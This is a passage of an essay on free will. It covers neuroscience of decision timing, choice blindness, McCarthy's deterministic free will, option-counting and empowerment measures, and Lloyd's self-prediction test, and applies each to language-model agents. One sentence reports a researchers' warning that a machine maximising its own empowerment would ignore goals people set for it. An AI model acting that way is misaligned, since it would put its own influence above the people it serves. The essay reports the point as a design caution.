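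Rusconi and Valleriani (2016), in *Predict or classify*, found another way the method can give misleading results. They simulated a random choice between two equivalent options, with nothing in the earlier signal that could predict the outcome. When they lined up the simulated trials by the moment of choice, as these experiments do, standard software still sorted them correctly more often than chance using the signal from long before that moment. Soon's team also warned, in a press release carried by the German science news service idw, that their study did not finally rule out free will, because they did not know whether a person could still reverse the prepared decision.

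### Noise drifting to a threshold

Libet assumed that a decision, or at least preparation for one, starts when the readiness potential does. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that nothing special happens at that point. In their model, activity *x* in the brain's movement areas changes at each small step of time Δt by

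Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, since the participant knows she is supposed to move sooner or later. The term *kx* makes activity leak away, ξ is a fresh random number at each step, and *c* sets the size of the random part. She moves when *x* crosses a threshold. The push brings *x* fairly near the threshold and keeps it there. After that, the exact moment of crossing depends mostly on noise.

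According to the model, the smooth build-up results from averaging. If someone averaged a river's level over the days before each flood, they would find a steady rise even if the rain fell at random, because they would have left out every time the river rose and then went down without flooding. Researchers who average brain activity before movements likewise leave out every time the activity rose and no movement followed.

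Libet and colleagues had considered a random-walk explanation in 1983. They replied that something would still have to start the drift at the onset of the readiness potential. In Schurger's model, nothing has to start the drift, because the fluctuations are continuous and the apparent onset comes from the averaging.

Schurger and colleagues tested the model on 16 people who did Libet's task. They chose its settings to fit how long people waited before moving, and the same settings closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential (r² = 0.96). In a second experiment, they interrupted people with clicks at random times and told them to press a button as soon as they heard one. If activity is always fluctuating, some clicks will arrive when it is already near the threshold, and people should respond faster to those. The quickest third of responses did follow a slow build-up that had begun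 before the click, although nobody could have been preparing for a click they didn't expect.

If the model is correct, the decision to move *now* comes about 150 milliseconds before the movement, roughly when people say they feel the urge, so there is no long unconscious head start. Schurger and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that the readiness potential *could* come from such fluctuations, and some evidence suggests that noise does not fully explain it. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) found that brain signals vary less from trial to trial as a self-initiated act approaches, which suggests that some consistent preparation also occurs.

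*Probing for intentions*, published in 2025, describes both the process behind the readiness potential and its role in starting an action as still contested. The paper also reports that the early part of the potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move.

### Choices that matter

Choosing when to flex a wrist, as Libet's participants did, has no legal consequences. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, therefore compared arbitrary choices with choices that people had a reason to care about. Eighteen people rated charities and then saw them in pairs. In some blocks of trials, they pressed a key to choose which of the two should get $1,000. In others, each charity got $500 whichever key they pressed. The screens and keys were the same in both kinds of block.

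People took 2.33 seconds on average to choose in blocks where the choice mattered and 0.99 seconds in blocks where it didn't. Their choices matched their earlier ratings 91% of the time in the first kind of block and 52% of the time, close to chance, in the second.

Maoz and colleagues found the readiness potential before arbitrary presses, but could not reliably distinguish it from zero before choices that mattered. They expected this result if the potential comes from random fluctuations, because someone who prefers one charity doesn't need such fluctuations to choose it. The result is also a serious problem for the view that the potential is the general mark of an unconscious decision.

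The readiness potential's absence before the choices that mattered is less certain than its presence before the arbitrary ones. In the original analysis, the evidence for its absence was inconclusive, and it became moderate only when Maoz and colleagues measured from a different baseline. Five of the 18 people still showed a significant downward trend before the choices that mattered, compared with 14 before the arbitrary ones. A missing readiness potential also doesn't show that conscious thought made the decision, because some other unconscious process might have made it in a part of the brain that this electrode doesn't pick up well.

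Researchers still don't agree on what a voluntary act is. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) repeats a proposal that several features together make an act voluntary: the agent is conscious of it, it is spontaneous, nothing outside triggers it immediately, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. Most experiments have studied only one of these features. Libet studied spontaneous wrist movements, which his participants had hardly any reason to make. People give to charity for reasons, but their gifts need not be spontaneous.

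### Choice blindness

In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues published an experiment that casts doubt on whether people know why they made their decisions, which is a separate question from when they notice them. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the design. Participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women and said which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

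Participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. They then explained choices they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the swapped face had, which can't have been why they picked the other one. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, explanations of real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in how certain, specific or emotional they were. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that other researchers have also found the effect in consumer preferences and moral judgements.

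Some participants may notice swaps they don't report. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) found signs of this in people's pupils and behaviour. That would make the blindness less complete, but a person who half-notices a swap and then praises the wrong face is still giving a false account of her choice.

The experiment shows that a fluent and sincere explanation is not good evidence of what produced a choice, but it does not follow that people never know their reasons. A participant may well have picked the first face for a good reason and forgotten it, and most people would notice a switch in a more important choice, such as their choice of spouse.

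### A human baseline for machines

None of these experiments tests determinism, and a prediction that is right 57% of the time is compatible with determinism being true or false. The experiments also don't settle whether conscious deliberation produces the choices people care most about. There is decent evidence that brain activity connected with a spontaneous movement precedes the reported intention to move, though that activity may be mere fluctuation. There is stronger evidence that people misreport their own reasons.

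A common argument holds that a language-model agent doesn't choose, because computation it cannot report fixes what it will do before it produces a word about choosing. If Libet was right, something similar was true of his students. If Schurger is right, noise largely fixed when they moved, which gives little more support to the idea that they consciously initiated the movement. Anyone who still wants to require conscious initiation of machines should offer some evidence that people have it, and should probably look for that evidence in deliberate choices.

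The same goes for self-knowledge. Many of Johansson and Hall's participants gave false reasons for their actions, so a false reason alone doesn't show that an agent didn't choose. (Lloyd's test raises the separate question of whether a system can predict its own choices.) But sharing this weakness with humans doesn't show that a machine can choose, since a thermostat also lacks self-knowledge.

A fairer comparison would use something people do well. In Maoz's experiment, when the charities differed clearly and the money depended on the choice, people's choices matched their earlier ratings 99% of the time. This held whether or not their decisions began consciously, and an experimenter can check a machine for the same agreement.

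## McCarthy's chess program and the measurement of choice

John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", proposed that a program, even a deterministic one, has a simple form of free will if it generates possible actions, works out the result of each and takes the one whose result it prefers. Chess programs do this, so McCarthy held that they have a little free will.

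### What a deterministic machine can do

McCarthy wanted programs to choose actions the way people often do, by comparing the results of the different actions they can take. But a deterministic program will only ever take one of those actions, so it isn't obvious that it "can" take the others. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) looked for an exact sense of "can" in which a deterministic program has alternatives.

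They pictured the world as a network of automata, simple machines that send signals to one another. Each automaton's next state depends only on its present state and the signals it receives, so the whole network is deterministic. To find out what one automaton can do, you replace the signals it sends to the others with signals of your own. If some sequence of these signals would eventually produce a given result, the automaton can produce that result, whatever it actually does.

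Their worked example has three automata, all starting at zero. The second is a counter that goes up but never down. At the first step, the first automaton sends it a 2, so the counter jumps from 0 to 2 and will never show 1. If you cut the line from the first automaton to the counter and send a 1 instead, the counter does show 1. So the first automaton can make the counter show 1, even though it never does. The third automaton can't, because whatever it sends, the first one still adds 2.

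What a person can do depends on where you make the cut. If you cut at the joints and move the limbs yourself, a man can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would carry him over it. If you cut where the nerves enter the muscles, he can't, because his muscles are too weak. He can ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright. McCarthy and Hayes suggest that ordinary speech most often fits a cut further in, at an imagined "organ of will" that passes decisions to the rest of the brain. In that sense, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy and Hayes don't think any one cut is right for every purpose.

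They also give a reason for a program to use this notion when it deliberates. Until it has finished, it has not yet computed what it will do, so it makes sense for it to treat every action it could output as open. (Seth Lloyd later built a test for free will around a similar idea.)

This notion of "can" is a precise version of the conditional reading of "could have done otherwise", and has the same weakness, since it implies that Danielle could have picked up the blond puppy. The definition also implies that almost anything has alternatives. If you cut the wire from a thermostat to the boiler, you can turn the heating on or off yourself, so by this definition the thermostat can do either at any moment. McCarthy and Hayes observe that what an automaton can do depends on its place in the network, not on the automaton itself. To distinguish a chess program from a thermostat, McCarthy had to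 examine how each works internally.

### Simple deterministic free will

McCarthy (2000) returns to the problem in *Free Will – Even for Robots*, where he separates what an agent can achieve from its knowledge of what it can achieve. He remarks that East Germany denied its citizens choices, not the kind of free will that some people hope to get from quantum mechanics. A robot would benefit from knowing its choices, because it could then notice that it has too few and arrange to have more next time. The simplest case of such knowledge is "I can, but I won't," a phrase he borrows from the four-year-old Sarah McCarthy.

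McCarthy thought free will comes in degrees: a car has none, a chess program has a minimal kind and a human being has a lot. The program has some because it considers alternative moves. But it compares only their scores, whereas a human player compares the resulting positions in detail. A human can also think about the moves as a set and notice, for example, that the opponent's position is cramped.

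McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, reduced the proposal to two formulas, and he went on revising the paper until 2005. A situation *s* is a state of the world, and Result(*a*, *s*) is the situation that would follow if someone did action *a* in *s*. With the notation slightly tidied, the formulas for an actor with two possible actions are:

1. Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*)), *s*)
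2. Choose(actor, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = if Prefers(actor, Result(*a*₁, *s*), Result(*a*₂, *s*)) then *a*₁, else *a*₂

The first formula means that the actor does whatever she chooses. The second means that she chooses *a*₁ if she prefers its result to that of *a*₂, and otherwise chooses *a*₂.

McCarthy applies them to a man called greedy John, who is in situation S₀ and can do either A₁ or A₂.

1. If John does A₁, the result is S₁, in which he has $2 million.
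2. If he does A₂, the result is S₂, in which he has $1 million.
3. John prefers any situation in which he is richer to any in which he is poorer, so he prefers S₁ to S₂.
4. By the second formula, Choose(John, A₁, A₂, S₀) = A₁.
5. By the first formula, Occurs(Does(John, A₁), S₀). In other words, John does A₁.

Steps 1 and 2 give the result of each action but do not determine which one John will take, so McCarthy calls this part of the theory nondeterministic. John's greed and the two formulas then leave only one possible action. The whole process is deterministic, but it uses a list of alternatives to reach that action. McCarthy thinks people feel free because they can observe the stage at which they have identified their options.

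The alternatives are part of John's picture of the world, which is approximate and may be wrong. Nothing in the theory implies that he could have done A₂ with the past and the laws of nature unchanged, so it won't persuade anyone who accepts the consequence argument. That doesn't seem to bother McCarthy, who is willing to call what John has "imitation free will if your philosophy forbids calling it real free will".

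McCarthy deliberately leaves out praise and blame, and he doesn't explain where John's greed came from. But he points out that an old legal test of insanity, whether the defendant was "unable to understand the nature and consequences of his acts", is essentially his own criterion. Comparing consequences is therefore plausibly part of what blame requires, even if blame requires much more.

A simple system can meet this criterion. An ordinary thermostat fails because it reacts directly to the temperature, but a heating controller would pass if it predicted the temperature an hour ahead with the boiler on and with it off, then picked the setting that would bring it closer to the target. McCarthy would probably have accepted this, since he rejected Dennett's view that free will requires a complex system and thought that greedy John might be about as simple as a system with free will can be. List,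 by contrast, denies that even a chess program has free will.

### Searching and looking things up

Two programs can select moves in tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) in different ways. One tries each legal move, works through the possible replies and picks the move with the best outcome. The other looks up the current position in a table and plays the move listed there. The game has only a few thousand positions, so the table is easy to store. If someone fills it in by running the searching program on each position, the two programs will always make the same moves.

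McCarthy holds that the searching program has simple deterministic free will and the table program does not, because the table program never considers an alternative. His test therefore concerns how a system is built as well as how it behaves. Many other proposed tests for machines rely on what an observer can see from outside.

The difference between the two programs never shows up in play, but one reason to care about it is that it would show up if the goal changed. Suppose you want both programs to lose on purpose so that a small child can win. You only need to reverse the searching program's preference, and it will find losing moves by itself. The other program would need a second table, and another for every further change. The searching program can therefore adapt to a change in what counts as a good result, which is at least a primitive kind of reasons-responsiveness.

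Tables also become impractical in bigger games. The American computer scientist Ken Thompson built programs that use a table to play chess endings with up to five pieces, but a table for the whole game would be far too large to make. McCarthy therefore conjectured that any successful chess program must compare consequences.

This conjecture looks less secure now. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a neural network that played online blitz chess at grandmaster level without searching through the positions its moves might lead to. It had learned from positions that a conventional chess program had evaluated. It compared its options by estimating how good each legal move was, then played the best one. McCarthy had considered a version of his theory in which an agent has preferences between actions instead of between their results. He doubted this version because he could not see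 what an ordinary preference between actions would be, other than a preference between their results. The network is therefore a borderline case for his theory.

McCarthy accepts that much human action is also a direct reaction to the situation, made without comparing consequences, and that practice often replaces deliberate choice with automatic response. A learner who wonders whether to brake is exercising simple free will, while an experienced driver who brakes without thinking is not. Yet it would be strange to hold the learner more responsible for an accident. The test seems to work better for particular decisions than for whole agents, since a competent adult passes it only some of the time. Still, the experienced driver can go back to weighing her options when something unusual happens, whereas the tic-tac-toe program that looks up its moves in a table cannot weigh options at all.

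The criterion concerns internal structure, so it is hard to check from outside. McCarthy doubted that even apes compare consequences and suggested an experiment to test this. An ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off that side of a shelf. The prize then bounces off six baffles, all in plain view, and reaches either the ape or a rival. The experimenter sets each baffle one of two ways at random, so there are 64 arrangements. If an ape that has practised on 32 of them gets the other 32 right without further trial and error, McCarthy thought we could reasonably conclude that it predicts where the prize will go.

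An ape that relied on a table of the 32 practised arrangements would fail this test. But it might pass by using a simple rule that works for all 64, so success would be good evidence but not proof. The same difficulty arises when researchers test a neural network this way, though they can also examine the network's workings directly.

A language-model agent often writes out several plans, and what might go wrong with each, before it acts. If that comparison determines which plan it carries out, the agent passes McCarthy's test. If the agent would have carried out the same plan whatever it wrote, the written comparison is no evidence that it passes. The agent might still pass because of some comparison inside the network that never appears in the text.

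### When one situation is freer than another

A tic-tac-toe program that uses search can choose from nine squares at the start of a game but only one at the end of a long game. It works the same way both times, but it clearly has more choice at the start. McCarthy wanted to express this difference too. People often try to keep their options open, for example by driving to work instead of cycling so that they can shop on the way home.

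McCarthy calls situation *s*₁ at least as free as situation *s*₂ if every fact that a person could bring about by a single action in *s*₂ is one she could also bring about by a single action in *s*₁. In symbols, with *f* standing for any such fact:

*s*₁ ≥ *s*₂ if and only if, for every *f*, (∃*a*) Holds(*f*, Result(Does(person, *a*), *s*₂)) → (∃*a*) Holds(*f*, Result(Does(person, *a*), *s*₁))

So if driving lets you do everything that cycling does and also bring home the shopping, driving leaves you freer. But if only cycling lets you take the path along the river, the ordering doesn't rank the two.

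Taken literally, the definition ranks very few situations. A prisoner can ensure that he is in his cell at noon by sitting there. Someone at home across town can't ensure that by any single action, so being at home does not count as at least as free as being in prison. The obvious fix is to consider only facts that are worth bringing about, but then somebody has to decide which those are.

More choice isn't always better. People sometimes limit their own future choices, for example by burning their bridges or promising to love each other until death. McCarthy suggests that they may fear their own future preferences or benefit now from the commitment, but he found it too difficult to formalise the conditions under which less choice is better.

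### Counting options

Economists have a similar problem when they compare people's opportunities. If one person counts as freer than another only when she has all of the other's options and some more, most pairs of people can't be ranked. The simplest way to compare everybody is to count their options. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) showed that counting is the only ranking that satisfies three plausible-looking axioms.

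They apply the axioms to menus, meaning sets of options from which a person will pick one. Write A ≿ B when menu A gives at least as much freedom as menu B, A ≻ B when it gives more, and A ~ B when they give the same. The ranking must be transitive, so that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. The axioms are:

1. {x} ~ {y}. All menus with only one option give the same freedom, because none of them offers any choice.
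2. {x, y} ≻ {x}. Two options give more freedom than one of them alone.
3. A ≿ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≿ B ∪ {z}, where z is a new option that is on neither menu. Adding the same thing to both menus, or removing it from both, does not change how they compare.

The theorem is that the only ranking that satisfies all three is the one on which A ≿ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B.

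Drinks menus can illustrate the proof. The first axiom gives {tea} ~ {juice}, and adding coffee to both menus gives {tea, coffee} ~ {juice, coffee}. The first axiom also gives {coffee} ~ {milk}, and adding juice to both gives {juice, coffee} ~ {juice, milk}. So {tea, coffee} ~ {juice, milk}, although these menus have no drinks in common. Repeating these steps with longer menus shows that any two menus of the same length give the same freedom.

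The second axiom gives {tea, coffee} ≻ {tea}, and adding juice to both gives {tea, coffee, juice} ≻ {tea, juice}. In the same way, adding a drink to a menu of any length increases freedom. Crossing drinks off a longer menu until it is the same length as a shorter one leaves a menu that gives the same freedom as the shorter one. The full menu gives more freedom than the trimmed one, so it also gives more than the shorter one.

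Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this way of judging freedom "naive". The Indian economist Amartya Sen objected that it ignores what the options are worth. A choice among three dreadful things surely doesn't give a person as much freedom as a choice among three good ones, and adding a trivial or horrible option doesn't necessarily make anyone freer.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, argues that the first axiom causes most of the trouble. He weakened the second axiom so that an extra option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, and weakened the third so that it applies to adding an option to both menus but not to removing one. The only remaining rankings count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. With a limit of one, all menus rank equally. Foster accepts that counting is hard to avoid if we know only how many options there are. But we usually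 know something about a person's preferences, and then the first axiom requires us to say that a woman whose only possible job is one she loves has exactly as much freedom as a woman whose only possible job is one she hates.

Judging a menu only by the quality of its options works no better. Foster imagines a graduate named Jill, whose favourite career is civil engineering. If a menu is only as good as its best option, she is as free when civil engineering is the only career open to her as when she can choose it from among dozens. Foster also considers the case where Jill isn't sure what she will want. One menu then gives her at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every set of preferences she might turn out to have. This explains why extra careers are valuable to her, but someone still has to decide which preferences to include.

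Counting also ignores how similar the options are. A second brand of cola adds less freedom than a first cup of coffee. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) describes a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu to group similar options and count the groups. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) compares menus by their range, so a medium coffee adds nothing to a menu that already has a small and a large.

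These problems are particularly serious for machines. A language model typically picks each fragment of text from a vocabulary of many thousands. If every fragment counts as an option, the model has far more choice at each step than Jill has when she picks a career. But most fragments would produce nonsense, and many of the rest would not affect what the model goes on to do.

### Empowerment

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that counts distinguishable results instead of actions. They called it empowerment and, according to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), meant it to capture "how much control or influence" an agent has. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even if they have no wine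 to open, because being prepared is useful whatever they later want.

Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what its sensors detect later. Channel capacity is a term from communication engineering for the most information that a noisy line can reliably carry. Here the agent's actions are the messages and the world is the line:

𝔈 = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

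A is the action and S is the later sensor reading. H(S) is how uncertain the reading is, measured in bits, and H(S|A) is how uncertain it remains once you know the action. The difference is the information the action carries about the reading. This amount depends on how often the agent takes each action, and "max" means we use the frequencies that make it largest.

If every action has exactly one result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reach. Suppose a robot must move one square north, south, east or west at each turn and can sense which square it is on. On an open floor, its four moves lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In an east-west corridor, it can reach only two squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. At a dead end, it can only go back, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

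In the maze that Klyubin and his colleagues used, the agent could also stay where it was, and it stayed put if it tried to walk into a wall. This raises the figures to log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits, on an open floor and log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, in a corridor. Over two turns on an open floor, the agent has 25 possible sequences of actions, but many end on the same square. It can reach only 13 squares, so its empowerment over two turns is log₂ 13, about 3.70 bits. Options that make no detectable difference therefore don't count, which deals with part of the problem of trivial options.

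Randomness in the world doesn't count either. Suppose the robot in the corridor has slippery wheels and goes the wrong way one time in ten. It can still end up on either of two squares, but its empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. If the wheels slip so badly that it goes each way half the time whatever it tries, its empowerment is zero.

Bad options are harder to deal with. Measured over several steps, empowerment does count against some of them, because a robot that falls into a pit can't reach much afterwards. Otherwise, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts it, empowerment measures possibility and not reward. A square with a charging point and a square with a puddle count equally if the robot can reach as much from one as from the other. Salge and colleagues warn that a machine designed to maximise its empowerment won't pursue a goal people have set for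 it if reaching that goal would leave it with little influence. Sen's objection therefore applies to empowerment as well.

### A robot that moves at random

A more basic problem with empowerment as a criterion of choice is that, because the formula takes a maximum, the result doesn't depend on how the agent actually picks its actions. Imagine three robots on the open floor with identical hardware but different software. One plans a route, one picks a direction at random and one always goes north. All three have an empowerment of 2 bits.

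This is intentional, since Salge and colleagues define empowerment as what an agent could do to the world, whether or not it does it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies such measures to people who share their surroundings with a robot, similarly treats the maximising pattern of actions as "a device for scoring the state" rather than a prediction of what the person will do. Some researchers have extended empowerment to agents that adjust their later actions to what they observe. This is closer to how people act, but the calculation still uses the best possible pattern of actions rather than the agent's own.

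Measuring the information that actually passes from a robot's actions to their results would not help, because it would rate a robot that plans where to go as less free than the robot that picks directions at random. The random robot would score the full 2 bits, since its actions vary as much as possible and completely determine where it ends up. A deterministic planner would score zero, since it would always make the same move in exactly the same situation.

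People, too, can have few options and still be able to choose between them. A prisoner can reach less floor than a robot vacuum cleaner in a large living room, but he can consider whether to appeal. McCarthy made the same point about machines when he concluded that what an agent can do depends on its environment and not on its internal structure. He thought this held for people as well. A regulator who wants to know how much damage a machine could do has good reason to measure something like empowerment, but she would have to examine how the machine selects its actions to find out whether it chooses.

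## Lloyd's test for free will and the limits of self-prediction

McCarthy and Hayes gave a deterministic program a reason to treat its options as open, because it can't predict which one it will take until it has finished computing. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the American physicist Seth Lloyd bases an account of the sense of freedom on this point. He argues that people feel free because they can't in general know what they will decide before they decide it, even if determinism is true. A machine that can reason about itself would be in the same position.

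One of Lloyd's examples is his lunch order at a restaurant in Santa Fe. He and his wife went there for years, and he always studied the menu for a long time and then ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew exactly what he was going to order.

### The four questions

In Alan Turing's original test, a machine tries to convince a human questioner that it is human. Lloyd's test has no questioner. A "decider" (he borrows the word from George W. Bush) asks itself four things:

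1. Am I a decider, meaning something that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision?
2. Do I decide by recursive reasoning, meaning any process that a digital computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that it has free will. According to Lloyd, one that answers yes to all four is lying.

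A thermostat is a decider, but Lloyd thinks it hardly regards itself as free. It has only two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", and is too simple to model itself. The thermostat seems to pass the second question as he words it, since a computer can easily simulate a thermostat. It is therefore ruled out by the third question.

A computer's operating system, such as Windows or Android, does much better on the test. It decides which programs run and how much memory each one gets. Given enough extra memory, it could simulate any other computer, and it already has to account for its own memory use when it allocates memory. It doesn't have the outcome of a decision until it has run the algorithm that produces it. Lloyd concludes that an operating system seems to meet all the criteria for free will, though it need not be conscious. This goes further than his test allows, because the four questions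 concern only whether a decider will *believe* it is free.

### Why no method predicts every decider

Lloyd supports the fourth question with two mathematical arguments. The first adapts Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input.

Give every decider a number, and give every yes-or-no question a number as well. The argument then goes roughly like this:

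1. Suppose someone has written a program called Predictor. Given any decider and any question, it correctly reports whether the decider will answer yes, answer no or never answer.
2. Use Predictor to build a decider called Contrary. When Contrary receives question number *k*, it asks Predictor what decider number *k* will do with that question. If Predictor reports "yes", Contrary answers no. If Predictor reports anything else, Contrary answers yes.
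3. Contrary is itself a decider, so it has a number. Call it *c*.
4. Now give Contrary question number *c*. It asks Predictor what decider *c* will do, which means asking about itself, and then does something different.
5. So Predictor is wrong about Contrary. This contradicts step 1, so nobody can write Predictor.

Contrary is deterministic, but Predictor cannot predict its decision because Contrary can read the prediction and do the opposite. The result implies that any general method of prediction must fail for some decisions, not that all decisions are unpredictable. Lloyd adds that there is no general way to find out in advance which decisions those are. A method that is allowed to make mistakes can do better, but it will still fail some of the time.

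The proof allows deciders unlimited time to think, which real ones usually don't have. Lloyd gives the example of a dog that has to fight if it hasn't decided to flee in time. If there is a deadline, and failing to decide by then counts as "no", anyone can in principle predict the decision by simulating the decider until the deadline. Lloyd therefore needs a second argument, about how long prediction takes.

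### Predicting a decider with a deadline

This argument uses a method that the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Suppose each decider has a limited number of computational steps, T, in which to answer. (T can grow with the length of the question and of the decider's description.) Let *f*(*d*, *k*) be decider *d*'s answer to question *k*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no or for silence. All the answers fit in a table, which might begin like this:

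| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Decider 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Decider 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Lloyd defines a new decider, *g*, by reading down the diagonal and reversing every entry:

*g*(*k*) = NOT *f*(*k*, *k*)

The diagonal here is 1, 0, 1, so *g* answers 0, 1, 0. It differs from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2, and so on down the table. The contradiction follows in four steps:

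1. Suppose some method can work out any entry in the table within the time limit T.
2. Then *g* can also answer within the limit, since it only has to look up one entry and reverse it.
3. So *g* is one of the deciders in the table and has its own row. The entry in that row for question number *g* is *f*(*g*, *g*), which by definition is what *g* answers.
4. But *g* was built to answer NOT *f*(*g*, *g*). It can't give both answers.

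So any general method for predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. But Hartmanis and Stearns showed that roughly T² steps are enough to compute *g*. The same reasoning applies when a decider tries to predict its own decisions, and Lloyd concludes that "it is more efficient to be oneself than to simulate oneself."

The mathematics is sound, but Lloyd sometimes overstates what it shows. He writes that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computational effort as we put into making them. The proof applies to the hardest cases for a fully general method, not to the average case. Lloyd's wife predicted his lunch with almost no effort, using a method that worked for him and a particular menu. The theorem does not rule out such specialized methods.

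"Longer" also refers to the number of steps, not seconds. Lloyd accepts that a fast computer simulating a slow brain could finish first, and he thinks it would be demoralising to have a machine tell you the decision you had struggled to reach. Researchers can already do something a little like this to language models. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) describes a simple statistical tool that reads a model's internal activity while it reasons in writing and predicts with high accuracy which way the reasoning is heading. Lloyd answers that a decision remains open *to the decider* even if a neuroscientist has already predicted it. That seems right, but it is a fact about what the decider knows, and it does not settle whether the decider could have decided otherwise.

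### Where the feeling of freedom comes from

Lloyd says compatibilists can take his results to justify a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists can take them to explain the illusion of free will. He doesn't claim to have shown that anyone has it. He also admits that a very simple automaton could be built to always answer "yes, yes, yes, no", but he thinks it would fool only itself. That is a reasonable reply if a person is testing herself, but a test that can be passed this way is useless to a court or a regulator.

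It is also doubtful that Lloyd has identified the source of the feeling of freedom. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, Blum and Blum (2022) agree that a decider doesn't consciously know its final decision until it makes it. But they think the feeling comes from recognising that there are options and having to keep deliberating to pick one.

Blum and Blum illustrate this with a design for a conscious machine. Many specialised processors compete at every moment to put a small piece of information on a tiny "stage", and the machine sends the winning piece to all the processors at once. When the machine plays chess, the question "Which move should I make?" reaches the stage, followed by possible moves and their consequences. All the processors then have the information that several moves are available and that the machine is evaluating them. Blum and Blum hold that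 this knowledge generates the feeling of free will. Much of the work happens off the stage, so the final move can seem to come from nowhere, yet the machine can rightly take credit for it. They do not think the machine has free will, because they define free will as the ability to violate physics, which nothing has.

Everyday cases favour their explanation over Lloyd's. You can't predict your next hiccup, but hiccuping doesn't feel free. Lloyd could reply that a hiccup isn't a decision, so it fails the first question of his test. A predictable decision is harder for him to explain. After enough lunches in Santa Fe, a person could surely predict that she will order the chile rellenos again. She would still feel free as she read the menu, because she would see other dishes and know that she could consider them. This suggests that the feeling of freedom comes from comparing options, which is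 what McCarthy's criterion was about.

### Unpredictability as a criterion

Lloyd uses unpredictability to explain the belief that one has free will. Some researchers go further and treat it as a sign of free will itself. They base their models of free will on the finding that genetically identical animals behave differently even in closely controlled conditions.

In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, the British physicist Hadley shows how easily a machine can seem unpredictable. He imagines a clockwork figure at a fairground that pours a cup of tea when someone inserts a coin, then either drinks it or leaves it. With one cog, it drinks every other time, which an observer soon notices. A second cog that also reverses the decision every seventh time makes the pattern much harder to spot. Ten cogs with ten positions each would give ten billion internal states, and one more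 cog that intervened once in 999,983 turns would make the figure look almost spontaneous. An engineer who could see the cogs would still predict every decision. Hadley concludes that "unpredictability is no test of free will".

Hadley wants a test that could show whether a visitor from another planet is a free agent in a spacesuit or an automaton. He proposes challenging the visitor to do something it would hardly ever do otherwise, such as walking up to a fire. If it always does the sensible thing regardless of the challenge, people will take it for an automaton. If challenges repeatedly make it do strange things, it has shown that it can do otherwise. A person who always signs with her right hand can pass by signing with her left. Hadley then describes a deterministic agent that would also pass. It weighs several goals in the usual way, but one of them is "independence", which it satisfies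 by responding to challenges.

The test identifies something people do when told they are predictable, but as a criterion it can err in both directions. A woman who refuses to put her hand near a flame, however often you dare her, is no less free than someone who does it. And a language-model agent that follows instructions will do many odd things on request, which looks more like obedience than independence. Hadley himself notes that people can misapply the test, as when they pray for a storm to stop, it stops, and they conclude that the storm had a choice.

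Agents are also often predictable because they choose well. The people in Maoz's experiment nearly always gave the money to a charity they clearly preferred, and nobody would conclude that they weren't choosing. Something similar seems to hold for language models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which an observer infers a single belief from some of a model's answers and uses it to predict the model's other decisions. Weak models follow the inferred belief only loosely, while stronger ones come closer to acting whenever the belief passes a threshold, which makes them easier to predict. If unpredictability were the criterion, models would count as less free as they got better at acting on what they believe.

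### Can language models predict their own answers?

Lloyd's proofs guarantee that some decisions will surprise the decider, but not that ordinary ones will. For language models this is something researchers can measure, by asking a model what it would do and then checking. A correct prediction doesn't show self-knowledge, however, if an outsider with the same evidence could have made it. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, therefore compared a model with an outsider:

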